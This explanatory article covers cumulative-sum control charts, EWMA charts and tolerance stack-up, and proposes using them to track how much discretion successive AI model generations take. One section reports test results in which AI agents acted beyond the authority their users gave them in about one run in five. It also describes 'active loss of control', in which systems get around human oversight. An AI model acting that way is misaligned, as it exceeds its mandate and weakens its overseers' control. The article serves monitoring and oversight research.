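# Cumulative-sum monitoring and tolerance stack-up analysis, and their use for tracking AI discretion across model generations

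## Why limits on each step can miss a small lasting change

A per-step limit, the most common kind of safeguard, applies to each measurement or change separately, so a long series can pass at every step and still finish far from where it began. Two methods from industrial engineering address this weakness. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of how far measurements have strayed from their target and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Tolerance stack-up analysis works out how far a finished assembly can end up from its design when every part is slightly off but within what the drawing allows.

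The same weakness may matter for AI, where developers replace their models every few months and each new model may make a few more decisions than the last without asking anyone.

### A noisy measurement and an average that has moved

*CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide by the statistical software maker JMP, gives the example of a printer who checks the colour of book covers by measuring the orange on a test page every day. The readings vary from day to day even when the press hasn't changed, and this variation is called noise. The target is the value the readings should centre on. Sigma is the standard deviation of the readings when the press hasn't changed, which measures how widely they usually spread. If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), about two thirds of readings fall within one sigma of the average and 99.73% within three.

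Now suppose a new batch of ink raises the average by one sigma, and the average stays there. This is a sustained shift, a lasting change in the average of a process rather than a single unusual reading. It is hard to see because the new readings look like old ones. Before the change, about one day in six already gave a reading at or above the new average, so no single day's measurement reveals the shift.

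### The Shewhart chart and its run lengths

Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality in the Bell telephone system, set out the standard tool for this situation in a memorandum of May 1924. Bell's engineers wanted consistent parts because they had to bury amplifiers, which made repairs expensive. They had also learned that adjusting a process after every fluctuation made the variation worse, so they needed a rule for when to leave it alone.

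A Shewhart chart plots readings in order, with a centre line at the target and a limit on either side, usually three sigma away. A reading outside the limits raises an alarm, and someone looks for a cause. *What are Control Charts?*, in the statistics handbook of the American standards institute NIST, explains that if the noise is normal and the process hasn't changed, a reading has a 0.00135 chance of landing above the upper three-sigma limit and the same chance of landing below the lower one. The total is 0.0027, or one false alarm in about 370 readings.

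The mathematics does not require limits at three sigma. NIST describes the accepted risk of about two in a thousand as purely arbitrary, and a lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare says a manufacturer might reasonably choose to respond a tenth as often if false alarms are expensive and bad parts are cheap.

Wide limits are slow to detect a small shift. Suppose the average has moved up by half a sigma. The upper limit, which was three sigma from the average, is now 2.5 sigma away, and the lower limit is 3.5 sigma away. If the readings follow a bell curve, each has a 0.0062 chance of falling above the upper limit and a 0.0002 chance of falling below the lower one, so its chance of raising an alarm is about 0.0064. If the readings are also independent, the average wait for an alarm is one divided by that chance, or about 155 readings. Statisticians call this the average run length. A good chart has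 a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a shift.

The run lengths below agree with those in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The last column follows from the same probabilities.

| Shift in the average | Chance that one reading raises an alarm | Average run length | Readings needed for a 90% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.0027 | 370 | 852 |
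| 0.5 sigma | 0.0064 | 155 | 357 |
| 1 sigma | 0.023 | 44 | 100 |
| 2 sigma | 0.16 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 3 sigma | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4 |

The chart is excellent at detecting large shifts but close to useless for a half-sigma shift, which makes alarms only about 2.4 times as frequent as they would be with no shift. At one reading a day, the printer would wait five months on average for an alarm, and one time in ten the wait would be almost a year or longer.

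Run lengths also vary widely around their averages, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the mean and a long tail. This is why the training site Quality Gurus, in *Every control chart eventually gives you a signal*, tells readers to expect early false alarms. On an unchanged process, the chance of at least one in the first 100 readings is about 24%. Chance can also delay the detection of a real change. In JMP's simulated colour data, the average rises by one sigma after the 35th reading, and the Shewhart chart raises no alarm in the next 35 readings. The chance of getting no alarm in that many readings after such a shift is about 45%.

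All these figures assume normal noise and can be well off for counts of rare events. NIST gives the example of a process that averages 0.8 events per sample. Its counts exceed the upper three-sigma limit by chance nine times in a thousand, compared with roughly one in a thousand for normal noise.

### Why tighter limits do not solve it

Tightening the limits to two sigma lets the chart catch a half-sigma shift after about 14 readings on average. But it also produces a false alarm every 22 readings on average, so an alarm is very weak evidence of a change. Another option is to watch for patterns, such as a run of readings on one side of the centre line. JMP reports that a standard set of such rules cuts the wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 44 readings to about 10, but makes false alarms much more frequent.

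Averaging works better if measurements are easy to take. The standard deviation of an average of five readings is that of a single reading divided by the square root of five, so a shift of one standard deviation in the readings equals about 2.2 standard deviations of the average. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart of these averages detects the shift after about 4.5 points, or about 22 readings.

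A small dataset in the same chapter shows the evidence that a Shewhart chart leaves unused. The target is 50 and sigma is 5, so the limits are 35 and 65. After seven readings, the process average jumps to about 56.5. The next eight readings all lie between 55 and 61, well within the limits, and the highest reading in the dataset (60.7) came before the jump. But those eight readings average 58.0. If the process hadn't changed, an average of eight readings would have a standard deviation of only 1.8, so 58.0 is about four and a half standard deviations above the target. Together the eight readings are very strong evidence of a change, but the Shewhart rule misses it because it checks each reading separately.

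Choosing to average the last eight readings requires knowing that the shift came after the seventh. A cumulative-sum chart does not require knowing when the shift happened, because it keeps a running total of deviations. With its usual settings, it detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 readings on average and gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart.

### Detection and accounting

The problems so far have come from noise, but a per-step limit can fail even without it, for a reason that has little to do with statistics.

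Suppose a company lets each new version of a product differ from the previous version by at most 2 points on some scale, which it can measure perfectly. Each version moves 1.5 points in the same direction, so a reviewer correctly approves every change under the rule. After twelve versions the product is 18 points from the original, nine times the largest change allowed in a single version. The rule permits this because it doesn't limit the total change.

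A small shift hidden by noise is a detection problem. If people can see every change and permit it, but compare each version only with the previous one, they have an accounting problem. The two are easy to confuse because both end with a large drift that nobody stopped, but they need different remedies. More data, or better use of the data, helps only with detection. The company above already had perfect data, but it lacked a fixed point to measure from and a cap on the distance from that point. Stack-up analysis can be used to set the cap, because it calculates what total a given number of tolerated deviations can reach, or how small each must be to keep the total within bounds.

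The choice of comparison point matters a great deal even when readings are noisy. Suppose the average rises by half a sigma with each version, and each version is measured once. On an ordinary Shewhart chart with a fixed target, the average is four sigma off target by the eighth version, and the chance that the chart has raised an alarm by then is about 99%. If each version is instead compared with the one before it, using three-sigma limits for the difference between two readings, the expected difference is always half a sigma, however far the average has already moved. Over ten versions the average moves five sigma, but the chance of even one alarm is below 5%. A cumulative-sum chart would not fix this problem if someone reset its target and running total to match each newly approved version.

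A similar distinction has begun to appear in work on self-improving AI systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates comparisons used to accept or reject one update from comparisons that track inherited outcomes across successive versions.

### Discretion over successive model generations

An AI system's discretion is the range of decisions it makes without a human deciding or approving each one. A coding assistant that works for an hour and then reports back has more discretion than one that asks before every command. A model generation is one model in a sequence of released or adopted models, each replacing the last. A new generation starts only when one model replaces another, not when the provider changes the same model's safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, calls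 such changes "version drift" and uses "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name.

Some developers intend to give AI systems more discretion in steps. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, sets out a plan for a system of checks in which AI agency is "incrementally expanded the more trust is established". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar general policy of reducing human intervention as agents prove consistent and predictable. A system can also take discretion that nobody granted. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports on tests by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which AI agents acted outside the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. That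 rate is high, but it doesn't show whether newer models overstep more than older ones.

This split resembles one that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to AI systems, because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems, until oversight becomes impractical. In active loss of control, the systems get around or oppose human oversight.

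Each generation of an AI model may be given, or may take, slightly more discretion than the last, with no single increase large enough to trigger a review. After enough generations, the total increase could be more than anyone would have approved in a single step. Could a developer or a regulator set a cumulative budget for discretion, measure how much of it each generation uses, and enforce the limit? Developers usually know what discretion they have given, so tracking it is mainly an accounting problem. Discretion that systems take must first be detected, and it shows up only in noisy test results and incident records. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI is now building its own successor* that leading laboratories say AI is doing more and more of the work of building its next version, which strengthens the case for asking this question now.

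Counting by generation would miss some of the movement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a new default for the company's coding agent on several subscription plans, which lets the agent work for longer without stopping for approval. A change of default can widen discretion without any new model. Anthropic's argument for it is that manual review can become habitual: users approved 97% of the permission prompts anyway, and auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Each of those approvals was a per-step check, and a check that passes 97% of what comes before it may not be restraining much. (It may also be that nearly all the requests were harmless.)

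*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports usage data in which the time Claude Code worked before stopping, among the longest sessions, rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Anthropic notes that the figure has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the user base doubled and people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

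Differences between model generations can be large and can go in either direction. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared neighbouring generations of open-source chat models on benchmarks of trustworthiness. Across 40 such comparisons, scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, against a rough estimate of 2.2 for chance variation, and nearly half the changes were for the worse. Changes of that size are not hard to detect, and those in opposite directions partly cancel, so the pattern looks more like large swings than gradual drift. But these scores measure trustworthiness in general, and discretion may behave differently, particularly where developers widen it on purpose.

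## How a cumulative-sum chart works

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, introduced the cumulative-sum chart in his 1954 paper *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. He built on a test Abraham Wald had published a few years earlier for choosing between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible.

In Wald's sequential test, an inspector weighs the evidence after each item and then accepts the batch, rejects it or tests another item, rather than waiting until a fixed number have been tested. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* gives a plan for batches where 1% defective is acceptable and 10% is not. The inspector rejects the batch if two of the first 15 items are defective, and can accept it after 24 items without a defect. The corresponding fixed-sample plan requires 52 items.

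Wald measured the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings so far if the average has shifted, divided by their probability if it hasn't. The test ends with the verdict "shifted" when the ratio reaches an upper boundary, or "unchanged" when it falls to a lower one. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives these boundaries. If the upper boundary is 90, every run of readings that ends in "shifted" is at least 90 times as probable after a shift as without one, so the verdict itself must be too. A tester who wants a 90% chance of catching a real shift and a 1% chance of a false alarm therefore sets the upper boundary at 0.90/0.01, or 90. By a similar argument, the lower boundary is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1.

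Monitoring has to continue after a test finds no change, because the press will print more covers tomorrow. Page's method therefore discards the old evidence whenever it stops pointing towards a shift, and immediately begins a new test. The process stops only when the evidence reaches the upper boundary.

### The running total

The chart first converts each reading x(t) into sigma units, z(t) = (x(t) − target) / sigma. It then updates a running total, which starts at zero:

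C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

It raises an alarm when C(t) is above h. Here k is the allowance, the amount the chart subtracts from every deviation, and h is the decision threshold. Both are in sigma units. A mirror-image total looks for downward shifts:

D(t) = max(0, D(t−1) − z(t) − k)

The chart raises an alarm when D(t) is above h. Detecting both rises and falls requires both totals, because a fall makes the upward total take longer to raise an alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the example of an upward chart that raises a false alarm every 200 readings on average. If the process average drops by a quarter of a sigma, the wait for an alarm grows to about 970 readings.

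Without the allowance k, the sum of deviations would eventually cross any fixed threshold, even on an unchanged process. High and low readings cancel on average but not exactly, and the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of readings, reaching ten sigma after 100 readings. Subtracting k from every reading makes the sum fall by k per reading on average while the process is unchanged. After a shift of size d, the sum changes by d − k per reading on average, so it rises steadily if d is larger than k.

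The reset at zero prevents a long run of good readings from pushing the sum so far down that a later shift takes longer to detect. One of Maghsoodloo's data sets shows how much this matters. It has 35 hourly readings with a target of 12 and a sigma of 1.34, and the aim is to detect a rise to 13. Maghsoodloo plots the plain sum against a limit that starts at 8.1 and rises by half a unit every hour, which is equivalent to subtracting half a unit from every reading, but without a reset. The first 30 readings average slightly less than 12, and the last five are 15.0, 14.1, 13.9, 13.5 and 15.5.

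Without a reset, the sum is 23 units below zero by hour 30, after subtracting the allowances. Readings as high as those from hours 31 to 35 would have to continue for about 17 hours to bring it up to the limit of 8.1, and the process would count as in control until then. With a reset, the sum is zero after hour 30. It then rises to 2.5, 4.1, 5.5, 6.5 and 9.5, passing the limit at hour 35.

Because of the reset, C(t) always equals the height of the sum without resets above its lowest point so far. At every reading, this is equivalent to checking every possible starting date for the shift and keeping the one that gives the strongest evidence, so nobody has to know in advance which readings to average.

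### Why the allowance is half the shift

The value of k follows from Wald's ratio. Take readings in sigma units that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and compare an average of d with an average of 0. The height of the bell curve at z is proportional to exp(−(z − d)²/2) in the shifted case and exp(−z²/2) in the unchanged case. The logarithm of the ratio for a single reading is therefore

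−(z − d)²/2 + z²/2 = dz − d²/2 = d(z − d/2)

If the readings are independent, their probabilities multiply and these logarithms add. Each reading adds d(z − d/2) to the evidence for a shift. Dividing by the constant d leaves z − d/2, which is the step in Page's total with k = d/2. A chart meant to find a one-sigma shift needs k = 0.5, the usual default.

The result follows from the shape of the two bell curves, which cross halfway between the averages. A reading above the crossing point raises the total because it is more probable under the shifted average than under the old one. A reading below that point lowers the total, even if it is above the target.

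For d = 1 and h = 4, the total crosses the threshold when the likelihood ratio since the last reset passes e⁴, or about 55. This doesn't make the chance of a false alarm one in 55, because the test restarts after every reset and always uses the most suspicious starting date. With enough readings a false alarm is certain, so the useful measure is how long one takes to occur.

The same derivation gives a different allowance for counts. Suppose each reading is the number of failures in 100 trials, and we want to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%. The formula that Bourazas gives for this case sets the allowance at 7.24 failures, slightly below the midpoint of 7.5. The rest of the recursion is unchanged, but a total of counts moves in fixed jumps, so only certain false-alarm rates are possible. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for these charts, covers both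 measured and counted data.

### Seven readings by hand

Take k = 0.5 and h = 4, with readings already in sigma units.

| Reading | Value z | z − k | Total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

The upward total passes 4 at the seventh reading, and the chart raises an alarm. The largest single reading is 1.9 sigma, well short of three, and an unchanged process gives a reading at least that far from target, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The fifth reading is above target by less than the allowance, so it lowers the total slightly without returning it to zero. The downward total stays at zero throughout.

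The 15 readings from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* give a similar result. Their average rose from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh reading, and the Shewhart chart gave no alarm. Before the shift, the upward total rises once, to 2.1 after a single high reading, and then falls back to 0.14. From the eighth reading on, it is 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 5.0 and 5.9. The chapter uses h = 5, and the total after the eleventh reading is 4.98 before rounding, so the alarm comes at the twelfth. With h = 4, it would have come at the tenth.

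### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold always gives an earlier alarm, but a very low one gives too many false alarms. Page introduced the average run length to compare, on one scale, the expense of false alarms with the scrap that the factory makes before anyone acts.

David Siegmund found an approximation for the run length of a one-sided chart that needs only a pocket calculator. Let s be the actual shift, g = s − k the amount the total gains per reading on average, and b = h + 1.166. Then

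average run length ≈ (exp(−2gb) + 2gb − 1) / (2g²)

When g is zero, the formula reduces to b². It includes the 1.166 because the total moves in jumps and usually lands a little past the threshold.

For k = 0.5, h = 4 and no shift, g is −0.5 and b is 5.166. The exponential is 175.2. Subtracting 5.166 and 1 leaves 169.0, and dividing by 0.5 gives 338 readings. The statistical software maker SAS publishes run lengths from a more exact numerical method, and the two methods agree well.

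| Shift | Siegmund's approximation | SAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 338 | 335 |
| 0.5 sigma | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 1 sigma | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 2 sigma | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The approximation is also useful for checking printed tables. For k = 0.25 and h = 6 with no shift, SAS lists a one-sided run length of 350.80, but Siegmund's formula gives 251. The 350.80 must be a misprint for 250.80, because SAS lists a two-sided run length of 125.40 for the same settings, and a two-sided chart on an unchanged process has half the run length of a one-sided chart.

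When a chart runs an upward and a downward total together, their alarm rates add, so one over the combined run length equals the sum of one over each separate run length. If the separate run lengths are equal, the combined run length is half as long. Bourazas tabulates h = 4.095 for a run length of 370, but that figure is for a single total. In a two-sided chart, it would give a false alarm every 185 readings on average. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, the documentation for a run-length calculator, gives h = 4.7749 as the value a two-sided chart needs to match the Shewhart chart's 370.

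Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and adds surprisingly little delay. For a two-sided chart with k = 0.5, SAS lists averages of 168, 465 and 1,277 readings between false alarms at h = 4, 5 and 6, and 8.4, 10.4 and 12.4 readings to detect a one-sigma shift. Each extra unit of h makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and adds two readings to the delay. Siegmund's formula explains the difference. On an unchanged process the total tends to drift down, so the formula's exponential term dominates and the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h. After a one-sigma shift the total rises by an average of half a sigma per reading, so one more unit of h takes two more readings. Getting 1,277 readings between false alarms on a Shewhart chart would require widening its limits to about 3.36 sigma, which would raise the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 44 readings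 to 109.

### Against the Shewhart chart at equal false-alarm rates

The table below compares the Shewhart chart with two-sided cumulative-sum charts that use three allowances. To make the comparison fair, all the charts are set to give about the same number of false alarms. The columns for k = 0.25 and k = 1 come from SAS. In the middle column, the run lengths for no shift and for a one-sigma shift come from SigmaXL, and the other values are interpolated between SAS's figures for h = 4 and h = 5.

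| Shift | Shewhart | k = 0.25, h = 8 | k = 0.5, h = 4.77 | k = 1, h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 368 | 370 | 358 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 29 | 35 | 68 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

With the standard settings, a cumulative-sum chart detects a one-sigma shift more than four times as fast as a Shewhart chart. This is consistent with the factor of about four that JMP cites from a 1976 paper by James Lucas. Pattern rules can make a Shewhart chart about as fast, but they cause frequent false alarms. NIST reports one about every 92 readings with the Western Electric rules, a common set.

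The Shewhart chart becomes faster than the standard cumulative-sum chart at shifts a little above 2.5 sigma. When the cumulative sum is at zero, a single reading has to exceed h + k, or about 5.3 sigma, to raise an alarm, whereas on the Shewhart chart it only has to exceed three sigma. After a four-sigma shift, the Shewhart chart takes 1.2 readings on average to raise an alarm, and the cumulative-sum chart with h = 5 takes 2.0. This delay of less than one reading is negligible if readings come a second apart, but it could matter a great deal if they come months apart and a large jump is dangerous. Many users run both charts together for this reason.

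Bourazas points out that an upward cumulative-sum chart with k = 3 and h = 0 is the upper half of a Shewhart chart, since any reading above three sigma triggers a signal and any lower reading resets the sum to zero. By the rule k = d/2, a Shewhart chart is the right choice for detecting a six-sigma shift.

Choosing the allowance therefore means judging which shifts matter. The k = 0.25 chart is the fastest in the table at half a sigma and the slowest of the cumulative-sum charts at two sigma and above. Some practitioners don't want alarms for small shifts. SigmaXL cites a recommendation by William Woodall and Frederick Faltin to use larger allowances, such as k = 0.9 with h = 4.65, so that alarms point to changes of practical importance. By Siegmund's approximation, that chart gives a false alarm about once in 11,000 readings. It takes about 8 readings to detect a shift of 1.5 sigma, 24 for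 one sigma and 300 for half a sigma. This setting suits a factory that can tolerate a half-sigma error, but it is a poor choice for detecting slow drift.

Individual run lengths here also vary widely around their average. When the average false-alarm run length is 370, SigmaXL's simulations give a median of about 255, so half of all first false alarms arrive before then. Chance can also make a chart seem faster in a demonstration than it usually is. In an example from Bourazas with 20 samples of five readings each, the average rises by 0.2 sigma after the tenth sample, which is 0.45 standard deviations of a sample average. The chart, with k = 0.25 and h = 5.6, raises an alarm at the thirteenth sample, three samples after the shift, while Siegmund's formula gives an average wait of about 22 samples. The ten shifted samples happen to average 1.38 standard deviations above target, about three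 times the expected amount.

### When the shift began, and how large it is

An alarm comes some time after the change that caused it, so investigators need to estimate when the change began. A simple estimate is the first reading after the total was last at zero. In the seven-reading example, the total has been above zero since the start, so the estimate is the first reading.

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) reprints from earlier work a set of simulated readings whose average rises by about one sigma after the tenth reading. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total is zero at the tenth reading, starts to climb at the eleventh and triggers an alarm at the sixteenth, so the estimate of when the shift began is exactly right. A Shewhart chart gives no alarm on any of the nineteen readings.

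The estimate of when the shift began is less accurate in other examples. In the 15 readings with a target of 50, the total was last at zero at the first reading, so the estimate puts the start of the shift at the second reading, when it actually began at the eighth. The estimate is wrong because the total was still slightly above zero at the seventh reading, at 0.14 sigma, or 0.7 points on the original scale. Had that reading been 51.7 instead of 52.5, the total would have returned to zero and the estimate would have been correct. In Bourazas's example the estimate is three samples too early. The estimate can also be too late, if a few low readings return the total to zero after a real shift. The last zero is a good place to start looking for a cause, but a mismatch of a few readings is not a good reason to rule out a possible cause.

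The same readings give an estimate of the new average. If N is the number of readings since the last zero, the formula is target + sigma × (k + C/N). This equals the average of those N readings, because the total contains each of their deviations less k. For the seven-reading example, it gives 0.5 + 4.2/7 = 1.1 sigma above target. For the data with a target of 50, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an estimate of 55.19, against a true value of about 56.5. The estimate is low because the wrong starting date includes six readings from before the shift. The correct date would have made it too high, since the five readings from the eighth to the twelfth average 58.3. The chart stops sooner when readings happen to run high, so an average that ends at the alarm tends to exaggerate the shift.

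### The head start

An automated process might use the estimate to correct itself. Here it would lower its setting by 5.19 points, leaving about 1.3 points of the shift in place. People who stop a machine and adjust it by hand can also get the adjustment wrong or fix the wrong thing. A process is therefore more suspect just after a restart, and also on its first day. An ordinary cumulative-sum chart is least sensitive at these times because its total starts at zero and has to climb all the way to h.

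Lucas and Crosier (2000), in *Fast initial response for CUSUM quality-control schemes*, a reprint of their 1982 article, dealt with this by giving the chart a head start, with both totals beginning at h/2 instead of zero. If the process is off target, the total has only half as far to go to reach h. If the process is on target, subtracting the allowance at each step soon removes the head start.

Lucas and Saccucci's readings can illustrate both cases. Suppose monitoring begins at the eleventh reading, when the average has already shifted. The values from there are 1.2, 0.5, 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a total that starts at zero goes to 0.7, 0.7, 2.8, 3.0, 3.6 and 5.1, triggering the alarm at the sixth reading. A total that starts at 2.5 goes to 3.2, 3.2 and 5.3, triggering it at the third. If monitoring begins instead at the first reading, with the process on target, the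 upward total goes from 2.5 to 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and zero, so the head start is gone after five readings.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, with h = 5, a head start cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. For a three-sigma shift, the average falls from 2.6 readings to 1.5, which is faster than the Shewhart chart. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. The faster detection applies only if the shift is present when the chart starts. SigmaXL warns that the figures without a head start apply if the process starts on target and shifts weeks later.

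## Related charts, optimality and what a chart cannot promise

### A weighted average that forgets old readings

A cumulative-sum chart gives the same weight to every reading since its last reset. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gives each reading less weight as it ages. It plots

Z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)Z(t−1)

where x(t) is the newest reading, Z(0) is the target and λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. The chart raises an alarm when Z(t) falls outside

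target ± L × sigma × √(λ/(2 − λ))

The square root accounts for the noise reduction from averaging. For λ = 0.2 it equals one third, so the standard deviation of Z is a third of sigma. L is the multiplier that sets the width of the limits, like the three in a Shewhart chart's three-sigma limits, and with λ = 1 the EWMA chart becomes a Shewhart chart. Because Z starts exactly on target, the exact limits are slightly narrower for the first few readings.

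On the 15 readings with a target of 50, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports an EWMA alarm at the tenth reading, two readings before the cumulative-sum chart's alarm. That lead is partly luck, since the cumulative sum was just 0.02 short of its threshold at the eleventh reading. Lucas and Saccucci compared the average run lengths of the two charts, with both set to give one false alarm in 465 readings.

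| Shift | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.133, L = 2.856) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 sigma | 139 | 116 |
| 0.5 sigma | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| 1 sigma | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 sigma | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 sigma | 2.57 | 2.62 |

The EWMA chart is faster for shifts smaller than the one both charts were designed for, and very slightly slower for large ones. Its weakness is that it has no reset. If Z is near its lower limit when the average jumps up by one sigma, Z has to climb all the way back, and the average wait becomes 13.3 readings. Lucas and Saccucci consider this unlikely, but suggest adding Shewhart limits to guard against it.

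The choice between an EWMA chart and a cumulative sum hardly matters at the settings people use. With one false alarm in 500 readings, Lucas and Saccucci's best EWMA chart finds a one-sigma shift in 10.2 readings, and Siegmund's formula gives 10.5 for the cumulative sum. With one in 5,000, the figures are 15.2 and 15.0. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) cites theoretical work in which even the best EWMA chart takes 23% longer than a cumulative sum, but that is a limiting value for very rare false alarms.

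### Run rules

The Western Electric Company published its run rules in a 1956 handbook so that line workers and engineers would read charts in the same way. They raise an alarm in any of four cases:

- one reading is more than three sigma from the target
- two out of three consecutive readings are more than two sigma away, on the same side
- four out of five are more than one sigma away, on the same side
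- eight in a row are on the same side

On the 15 readings, these rules give an alarm at the eleventh, because readings 8 to 11 are all above 55, which is one sigma over the target. (*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* puts the first run-rule alarm at the fourteenth, but that leaves out the four-out-of-five rule.)

The drawback of the full set of rules is a false alarm about every 92 readings. Bzik, writing for the standards organisation ASTM, imagines an instrument that takes 360 readings a day. Three-sigma limits alone give nearly one false alarm a day on average, and the full set of rules would give about four. A cumulative-sum chart with the same false-alarm rate as the full set would find a one-sigma shift in about seven readings by Siegmund's formula, compared with about ten for the rules. The rules' remaining advantage is that people can apply them by eye to a chart they already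 have.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

The delay before an alarm depends on when the shift comes and on where the chart stands at that moment, so "the fastest chart" means nothing until someone chooses which delay to count. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed counting the worst one. Let ν be the last reading before the change and T the reading at which the alarm comes. Lorden's measure is

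the largest value, over every ν and every possible history x(1), …, x(ν), of E[(T − ν)⁺ | x(1), …, x(ν)]

where E is the average and the plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The problem is to make this as small as possible among all rules whose average run length without a change is at least some number γ.

Lorden proved that Page's cumulative sum solves the worst-case problem in the limit as γ grows without bound, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it solves the problem exactly for every γ above one (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009, *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*). According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, his was the first optimality result for this problem, and its proof used one-sided hypothesis tests to assess detection procedures.

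The theorems assume independent readings that switch abruptly from one known distribution to another. For normal readings, knowing both distributions means knowing the size of the shift, d, and the optimal chart has k = d/2. A chart with k = 0.5 is therefore optimal for a one-sigma shift, but k = 0.25 detects a half-sigma shift faster. No single k is optimal for both, so the theorems don't cover a shift of unknown size, which is what most people who monitor a process face.

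In the worst case, the EWMA chart takes an average of 13.3 readings to signal a one-sigma shift, and the cumulative sum takes 10.4. The EWMA chart's lower average of 10.1 is not a counterexample, because it assumes Z is on target when the shift comes. The cumulative sum's average is 10.4 in both cases because it starts at zero, which is also its worst position.

### Unknown dates and unknown sizes

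A cumulative-sum chart picks the starting date with the strongest evidence. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all of them. If Λ(t) is the likelihood ratio of the newest reading, the two totals are

cumulative sum: V(t) = max(1, V(t−1)) × Λ(t)

Shiryaev-Roberts: R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × Λ(t)

The logarithm of V, when positive, is Page's running total multiplied by d. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is optimal for a different problem, in which the change comes long after monitoring began and people have restarted the chart after many false alarms. Moustakides and colleagues calculated average delays for both problems, assuming normally distributed readings, one false alarm per 500 readings, and charts designed for the true shift.

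| Shift | Worst case: cumulative sum | Worst case: Shiryaev-Roberts | Distant change: cumulative sum | Distant change: Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 sigma | 166 | 209 | 141 | 129 |
| 0.5 sigma | 25.4 | 28.8 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 sigma | 8.9 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

For a shift of half a sigma, Shiryaev-Roberts detects a change that comes long after monitoring starts about half a reading sooner than CUSUM, but takes three and a half readings longer in the worst case. It suits settings where false alarms do little harm and real changes are rare, though even then the gain is small unless the shift is tiny.

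Both procedures require d to be chosen in advance. The generalized likelihood ratio procedure instead uses the value of d that best fits the readings. If n readings in sigma units have passed since a supposed starting date and their deviations add up to S, the evidence for a shift of size d is dS − nd²/2. This is largest when d = S/n, the average deviation, where it equals S²/(2n). The chart takes the highest value over all starting dates. In effect, it compares the average of the last n readings with its standard error, for every n. For the eight readings after the jump in the small dataset, S is 12.9 and the evidence is 10.3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 30,000.

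By Moustakides' theorem, this procedure cannot beat a cumulative sum in the worst case at the exact shift the cumulative sum was designed for. It does better when the real shift is far from that value. It also has no simple recursion, so the computation grows with the length of the series. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) calls a direct version infeasible for an endless stream, and the usual remedy is to consider only recent starting dates. With a few hundred readings, a computer can check every starting date.

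### Guarantees without a known distribution

Every threshold so far depended on an assumed distribution. The e-detectors in Shin and colleagues' title remove that assumption, and betting is the easiest way to understand them. A gambler stakes one new dollar before each reading and bets that the process has changed. Each reading multiplies everything on the table by a factor L(t), which the designer chooses so that its average is at most one under every distribution that counts as unchanged. The fortune then follows

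M(t) = L(t) × (M(t−1) + 1)

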